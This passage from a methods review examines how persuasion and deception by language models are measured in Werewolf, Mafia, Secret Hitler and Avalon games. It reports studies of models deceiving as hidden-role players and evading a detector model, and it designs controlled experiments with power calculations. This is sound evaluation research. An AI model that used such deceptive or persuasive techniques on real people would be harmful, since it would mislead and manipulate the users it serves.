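|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill 70B | +0.086 | +0.010 | +0.023 | 97.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.091 | +0.019 | −0.016 | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.070 | −0.019 | −0.052 | 84.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.029 | +0.003 | −0.029 | 85.9% |
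| Gemma 3 12B | +0.073 | −0.030 | −0.058 | 79.5% |

Three of the five scores for models playing as Fascists are slightly positive, although Bauer's abstract describes these scores as consistently negative. Six of the ten hidden-role scores are negative, and all ten are small, since the formula treats any position between −0.25 and 0.25 as even.

Enacting liberal policies as Hitler lowers a player's impact score but builds the trust that gets Hitler elected, so a negative score isn't necessarily a sign of bad play. Gemma 3 12B had the worst score in the table and still won 79.5% of its games as Hitler. Bauer reports no impact scores for people, so we can't tell from these results whether people would have done better.

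The comparison with people rests partly on game length. The models' games averaged 7.6 to 8.4 rounds, 35% to 41% shorter than the people's average of 12.9. Bauer attributes this mainly to models' willingness to approve governments, because rejected governments prolong the game. People voted yes 53.1% of the time, while Gemma 3 12B did so 94.8% of the time. But Gemma 3 27B voted yes only 54.9% of the time, and its games still averaged 8.4 rounds. The smaller number of players, or the four programs that cast most of the votes, probably explains much of the difference.

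Bauer also ran a better-matched test of play, which put models into late positions from the human games and compared their votes with the expert players' votes. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the experts on 59.7% of votes, compared with 53.8% for a random player and 86.7% for a program that follows a strategy guide. Everyone faced the same positions, so this is good evidence that Llama voted differently from the experts. The test doesn't measure whether Llama could have persuaded anyone to change their vote.

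### Identifying the mafia from transcripts

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) judged models' deception more favourably in *Hidden in Plain Text*. They had copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play 35 ten-player games of Mafia, each with two mafia members. They compared these with 28 human games from an existing collection, whose players came from an online work site. GPT-4-Turbo then read the daytime messages and votes, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and guessed who the two mafia members were. The researchers took wrong guesses as a sign of good deception.

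The detector correctly identified at least one mafia member in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. It identified both in 8.1% of the model transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people did.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The detector read each game up to the end of each day, so the 198 transcripts come from only 63 games. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The human games also had fewer players on average, which makes random guessing more accurate and accounts for 2.5 of the 6 points. Kao and colleagues describe the result as consistent across days, but on the fourth day the detector did better on the model games (seven of nine correct) than on the human games (five of eight).

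The transcripts also differed in length. GPT-4o averaged 110 words per message and people averaged 6. In total, a model game contained roughly 29,500 words and a human game 430. Kao and colleagues argue that length did not prevent the detector from working, because its guesses improved as it read more days. But each new day also adds votes and deaths, so the improvement doesn't show that long messages are as easy to judge as short ones.

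A mafia member can also be hard to detect because everyone else writes the same way. All ten players in the model games were GPT-4o, so honest and dishonest players had similar writing habits. The same mafia member might stand out among people. UC Santa Cruz lists *Hidden in Plain Text* among its previously published works, which suggests but doesn't confirm that it was peer reviewed.

### Why the findings can differ

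*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, put AI agents and people into the same games of Avalon and randomly varied how many members of the Evil team were AI agents. Evil teams with AI agents did much worse than all-human ones, especially teams with one person and one AI agent. The abstract reports no win rates or sample sizes, so it is unclear how large the gap was or whether chance could explain it.

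The mixed team's especially poor results suggest that the partners had trouble coordinating, or that the contrast between them gave one of them away. If the AI agent were simply less persuasive than a person, a mixed team would probably do better than an all-AI team and worse than an all-human one. A model could therefore be persuasive by itself and still be a bad teammate for a person. The Avalon agent GRAIL did well with a human teammate, but it played on the Good side, where partners don't have to keep a secret together.

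These studies measured different abilities, in front of different audiences.

| Study | Speakers | Who responded | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Frontier models | People, one at a time | A changed opinion or a donation |
| Bauer | Open models from 2025 or earlier | Programs that choose actions without using chat | Winning, or improving the side's position |
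| Kao and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4-Turbo, reading afterwards | Avoiding identification |
| *Secret Robot* | AI agents on Evil teams | People playing Avalon | A team win |

One model could produce all four patterns. It might change a stranger's mind by supplying dozens of facts, and be hard to pick out among copies of itself. It might also help the wrong side in Secret Hitler by choosing bad policies, and lose at Avalon because its votes contradict its human partner's story, and better persuasion would not fix either of these two problems.

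### Language models as listeners

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so most tournaments use models as listeners too. The results apply to people only if models and people are persuaded for similar reasons.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and mark the replies that change it. The dataset had 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the original poster and judged every reply separately.

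The models matched the posters' reactions in only 54% to 59% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because each label records one person's reaction and another person might have reacted differently. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so they seem to share tendencies that people don't have.

Longer replies and replies with links were more convincing to both models and people. But people favored replies that brought in new material, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than people did.

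The choice of listener can greatly change a speaker's apparent success. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%, while the posters had accepted half. A speaker's success rate could therefore rise from 33% to 80% between two tournaments only because the second listener was more agreeable.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, examined how models weigh evidence. They had models act as the court in historical London trials. Without special instructions, the large models updated their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, whereas people often depart from it in predictable ways. One equation for such departures, with two possible answers, is

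odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

The strength of evidence here means how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Correct reasoning has α = β = 1. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that Eve is a werewolf, hears evidence of strength 2, and will vote against her if the chance reaches 50%. A correct reasoner reaches 46% and doesn't vote against her. A listener who overreacts to the evidence, with β = 2, reaches 63% and does. The same speaker, with the same message and the same facts, can therefore succeed or fail depending on the listener.

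Large models could follow such equations when given them in the instructions. Small models trained to persuade a mixture of these listeners changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on correct reasoners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. This gain was in persuading another model and might not carry over to people.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes another kind of simulated listener. The listener breaks each message into separate points, uses them to update a probability model of its beliefs, and writes a reply. Researchers can inspect these beliefs directly instead of inferring them from the replies. The preprint also includes conversations with 171 people, whose changes of opinion can be compared with the simulator's.

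Games that mix people and models could show whether model-only results carry over to people, but the available samples are small. In the Werewolf study based on a persuasion questionnaire, He and colleagues found that villager teams with one person won 7 of 10 games and werewolf teams with one person won 8 of 10. They see the same pattern across roles as in their model-only games, but the true rates could be anywhere from about 35% to 93% for the villagers and 44% to 97% for the werewolves, which would fit many other patterns too. Their human participants also scored as more compliant than the models. If people are also more compliant in play, tests with model listeners may understate how persuasive a speaker would be with people, as the test with the rational bot did for o3.

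Models can also be too easy to lead. SocialGym (He et al.) describes players run by Qwen3-1.7B copying one accusation word for word and then catching the right player. A tournament could count this as successful persuasion, although the listeners may only have been repeating recent text. SocialGym's figures for how often players followed a call to vote against someone therefore measure how those models respond, and people might follow such calls more or less often.

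Model-only tournaments are useful for comparing speakers in front of the same listeners, and for finding weaknesses that researchers can then test with people. For example, speaker A might persuade one listener model 40% of the time, while speaker B persuades it 30% of the time. If B leads with two other listener models, A's lead in the first test reflects how well it suits that listener. If A leads with all three, the models may share habits that people don't have, so the experimenter can replay a sample of the same positions with people.

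## Running a combined test and reading its result

The silent game, the swapped speaker, the record of listeners' plans and the move scores each miss things that the others can measure, so it makes sense to combine them in one experiment. For example, an invented seven-player version of Werewolf could have two werewolves, a Seer and four villagers. The tested player takes one seat, and a fixed mix of other models takes the other six.

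### The order of work

The researcher first writes down a claim that the results could contradict, such as "With the same mover and these listeners, the model's messages win more games than the reference's." A claim like "The model is manipulative" is too vague to test.

The reference player depends on the claim being tested, such as an older model for a claim about progress or a person for a claim about human ability. The prompts and settings then stay fixed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) to get steadier results. A lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can make its average score less precise.

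Next, the researcher pairs each player's mover with each player's writer, which gives four combinations. Each mover also plays the silent game, adding two more arms.

All six arms use the same deals, and the tested player holds each of the seven role cards equally often. The speaking order has to rotate as well. In a preprint, *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) ran thousands of Mafia games, nearly all among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. When players spoke in turn, the group eliminated the day's first speaker 1.66 times as often as expected by chance. When everyone wrote at the same time, there was no such effect. A model that often spoke first could therefore seem unpersuasive because of its place in the order.

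The researcher also records how every listener plans to vote before each discussion, and replays some days without the tested player's suggestion. They use move loss to check that a new writer hasn't changed the mover's play.

The last step before the games begin is to specify the main measure, the number of games and the rules for excluding games. The main measure is the gain in win rate from switching to the model's messages, averaged over the two movers. This average attributes half of any interaction effect to the messages.

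Naming one measure in advance matters because a researcher who tests many will probably find an apparent effect by chance. In the Werewolf replays by Li and colleagues, richer language changed the other players' votes 3.9 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did (p = 0.009). This result would be fairly strong evidence if it came from a single planned test, but it was one of 15. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which raises this one to about 0.13.

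### How many games the test needs

A test has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. For two win rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a 5% two-sided test, the number of games in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

To tell a 50% win rate from a 60% one, the researcher needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 games per arm. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation.

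An interaction effect takes more games to detect because it combines four win rates, and each adds chance variation. If all four are near 50%, detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points takes 7.84 × (4 × 0.25) / 0.01 = 784 games in each cell, or 3,136 in all. Detecting one of 5 points takes four times as many, or 12,544.

The same 3,136 games measure the average effect of the messages more precisely, because every game contributes to the average and averaging halves the chance variation. Together they can detect an average gain of 5 points, while the games with only one of the movers can reliably detect a gain of about 7 points or more. Adding 784 games for each of the two silent arms brings the total to 4,704. Since 784 is divisible by seven, the tested player holds each role card 112 times per arm.

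Miller explains that using the same deals in every arm can reduce these numbers, because some of the luck then cancels out. If results on the same deal had a correlation of 0.2 between arms, 308 deals instead of 385 would be enough to tell 50% from 60%. But replays of the same deal often produce different winners, so it is safer to plan for the full number.

Games of this kind are cheap to run when all the players are models. Li and colleagues ran 4,335 replays of single game days for about $195, and models played 900,000 hands of poker for *Game Arena* (2026). Human players cost far more: Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each person at least $70 in their 24 Diplomacy games with Cicero. At that rate, 3,136 games with just one person in each would cost about $220,000.

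### Why messages from one game count for less

Studies with people tend to measure the effect of individual messages because a game has only one result but may contain dozens of suggestions. To detect a rise in the persuasion success rate from 10% to 20%, a researcher would need 196 suggestions per speaker, according to the sample-size formula. At 25 suggestions per game, eight games would be enough if every suggestion were independent.

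They aren't independent, because they share a position, a speaker and the same few listeners. A villager who catches the speaker lying on the first day may reject everything it suggests afterwards. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction from survey statistics, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1).

Here *m* is the number of suggestions per game, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of suggestions in the same game. With *m* = 25 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 24 = 2.2. The researcher then needs 196 × 2.2, or about 432 suggestions, which takes 18 games per speaker. That is far fewer than 385 games, but a 10-point rise in the adoption rate may change the win rate by much less than 10 points, or not at all.

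Collecting more messages from the same games helps less than running more games.

| Games | Suggestions per game | Total suggestions | Equivalent number of independent suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 | 600 | 273 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 348 |
| 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 545 |

If the correlation between suggestions in the same game is ρ = 0.05, a game can provide no more information than 1/ρ = 20 independent suggestions, however many its players make. The same correlation would widen the interval for people's lead over Cicero in persuasion from about 4–17 points to about 2–18 points.

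The true correlation has to come from a pilot or from the data, and its effect can be much larger than in this example. In one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, a design effect of about 9. If the same people play in several games, their results are also correlated across games, and the analysis has to account for that.

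*GYROval* warns that the usual formulas for clustered data become unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters and tend to make results look too certain. Eighteen games is well below that. Li and colleagues' thousands of replays came from only 30 games, so they treated each game as one unit. To calculate p-values, they repeatedly picked games at random and reversed the sign of all the differences from those games. If the wording had no effect, these reversals should often produce an average difference as large as the real one.

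### What each pattern of results permits

Suppose the six arms produce these win rates, with 784 games in each.

| | Reference's messages | Model's messages | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference's play** | 44% | 48% | 45% |
| **Model's play** | 50% | 64% | 51% |

The model leads the reference by 20 points: 6 from play, 4 from messages and 10 from the interaction between play and messages (95% interval about 3 to 17). Without messages, it leads by 6 points (about 1 to 11), so it seems to be the better player. On the main measure, its messages add 4 points with the reference's mover and 14 with its own, an average of 9 (about 5 to 13), so the claim holds for these listeners.

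The listeners' records help explain the interaction. Suppose the model's messages raise the adoption of its suggestions by 12 points above the background rate with either mover, while the reference's messages raise it by 5. The model's writer then changes votes equally well in both pairings, but the changed votes win more games when the model's mover chooses the target, perhaps because the reference's mover picks the wrong suspects.

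Other results would support other conclusions.

| Result | What the researcher can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's advantage survives silence | Better play accounts for the part that survives | Its messages may still be good, since silence also removed its rivals' messages |
| The advantage vanishes in silence, but its messages don't change listeners' plans | The model needs the message channel, but there is no evidence that it persuades | It may plan better while writing, or learn from what others write |
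| Listeners' plans change, but wins don't | The messages influence these listeners | The changed choices may not matter, or there may be too few games to detect a gain |
| The advantage appears only with the model's play and messages together | The two skills depend on each other | The hybrids may have lost because their words and moves didn't match |
| The messages raise wins with both movers, and plans change | The messages cause part of the advantage | Useful facts may have done the work, which neutral summaries can test |

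Saying that an effect "vanishes" or that results "don't change" is justified only if the interval is narrow. With the reference's mover, the 4-point gain from the model's messages has an interval from about −1 to 9, so the gain could be zero or quite large. Li and colleagues had much better grounds for saying that wording did not affect trust, because their intervals for the change in trust scores stayed within 0.03 points of zero on a ten-point scale.

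If an advantage appears only when both components are present, the test should be repeated before anyone relies on the result. Huang and Xiao's agents rewrote private strategy notes after every game. Huang and Xiao tested notes from games with talk and notes from silent games, using each in both kinds of game. In the first group of agents, both kinds of notes did better in the kind of game they hadn't come from, and the 95% interval for the interaction excluded zero (−0.81, from −1.32 to −0.25, in log-odds of eliminating a mafia member). They then repeated the test with two more groups, following a plan fixed in advance. One group's estimate was in the same direction but inconclusive, and the other's was in the opposite direction. The combined estimate for all three groups was −0.19 (−0.54 to 0.17).

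The first interval covered chance variation between games but not differences between groups of agents. A repeat of the Werewolf experiment should therefore use new prompts and listeners as well as new deals. Using new listeners also shows how widely the conclusion holds. In Moore and colleagues' hidden games, testing o3 only on people would have led to the opposite conclusion about its persuasiveness from testing it only on the rational bot.

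### Faults that can void the claim

Unbalanced roles are easy to miss in a single win rate. Suppose two equally good models each win 60% of their games as werewolves and 40% in other roles. One plays a werewolf in half its games and wins 50% overall. The other plays a werewolf in two games out of seven and wins about 46% overall. A gap in overall win rates that disappears within each role is a sign of this imbalance. Roles were similarly unbalanced among the human players in the Cicero study, who played France, one of the strongest powers, 14 times and England only five times.

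*MINDGAMES* found that agents generally did better as mafia than in other roles. For future tests, its organisers provide a set of fixed opponents and a schedule of 96 Secret Mafia games with the roles in their normal proportions. This removes the imbalance in roles, but 96 games per agent are only enough to reliably detect a gap of about 20 points or more between two new agents.

Illegal moves can make an agent look weak at strategy or make its opponent look skilled. In the final stage of that competition, 50.3% of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. The top-ranked small-model agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made them in 129, and 61 of its games ended because an opponent had broken the rules. Games that stopped early lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a normal game lasts 8 to 12. The organisers suggest that if more than about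 30% of games contain errors and the typical stopped game ends before halfway, readers should treat the ranking as a measure of how well agents survive their opponents' failures.

A low error count can also be misleading. In the competition's Prisoner's Dilemma, the program replaced every invalid answer with "cooperate" and recorded no errors, so a player that couldn't follow the format would have seemed to be choosing cooperation. The researcher should log the original answers and compare error rates across all six arms. Dropping the games with errors can introduce bias if one writer's long messages cause more errors.

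The message swap can fail without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues' system sent a speaker's original words when it twice failed to produce an acceptable rewrite, which happened for 11% of the messages it was meant to make blunter. If swapping every message would add 10 points and the effect is proportional to the share swapped, leaving 11% unchanged would reduce the measured gain to about 8.9 points. Researchers can detect these failures by logging which text each listener received.

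Models may also treat copies of themselves differently. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in a game where players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, rather than "another AI agent", changed its contributions in five or six of nine combinations of prompts. The instructions named the opponent, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can recognise a copy from its writing. If they can, they might trust a copy's messages more or less than another model's.

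If the Werewolf experiment had this fault, the model's messages would help it only when its copies were listening. Shared habits of phrasing could produce the same result without any recognition. Varying what listeners are told about the speaker can help separate these explanations. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses a number-guessing game to distinguish the effect of facing an AI from the effect of facing an AI like oneself. A researcher can do the same by keeping the messages identical and telling some listeners nothing about the speaker, others that it is an AI, and others that it is a copy of them.

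Players that remember earlier games can change the test while it is running. In Huang and Xiao's study, 91% of the citizens' opening statements in the first games with simultaneous messages said the speaker was a citizen, compared with 30% of the mafia's, and the first vote picked a mafia member three times as often as chance. By the second and third games, the citizens' figure had fallen to 21%, and the first vote had lost much of its advantage over chance. If the win rate drifts with the game number, memory may be affecting the test. Clearing every player's memory between games prevents this, and running all six arms in random order keeps any remaining drift from favouring one of them.

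A test also needs a rule for handling games affected by technical failures. In 549 of Huang and Xiao's games, a shortage of computer memory deleted turns from agents' records. The researchers reported the fault and repeated the analysis without those games. Simultaneous messages still had a clear advantage over silence in all nine combinations of group size and mafia number they had tested, but some secondary findings no longer held.
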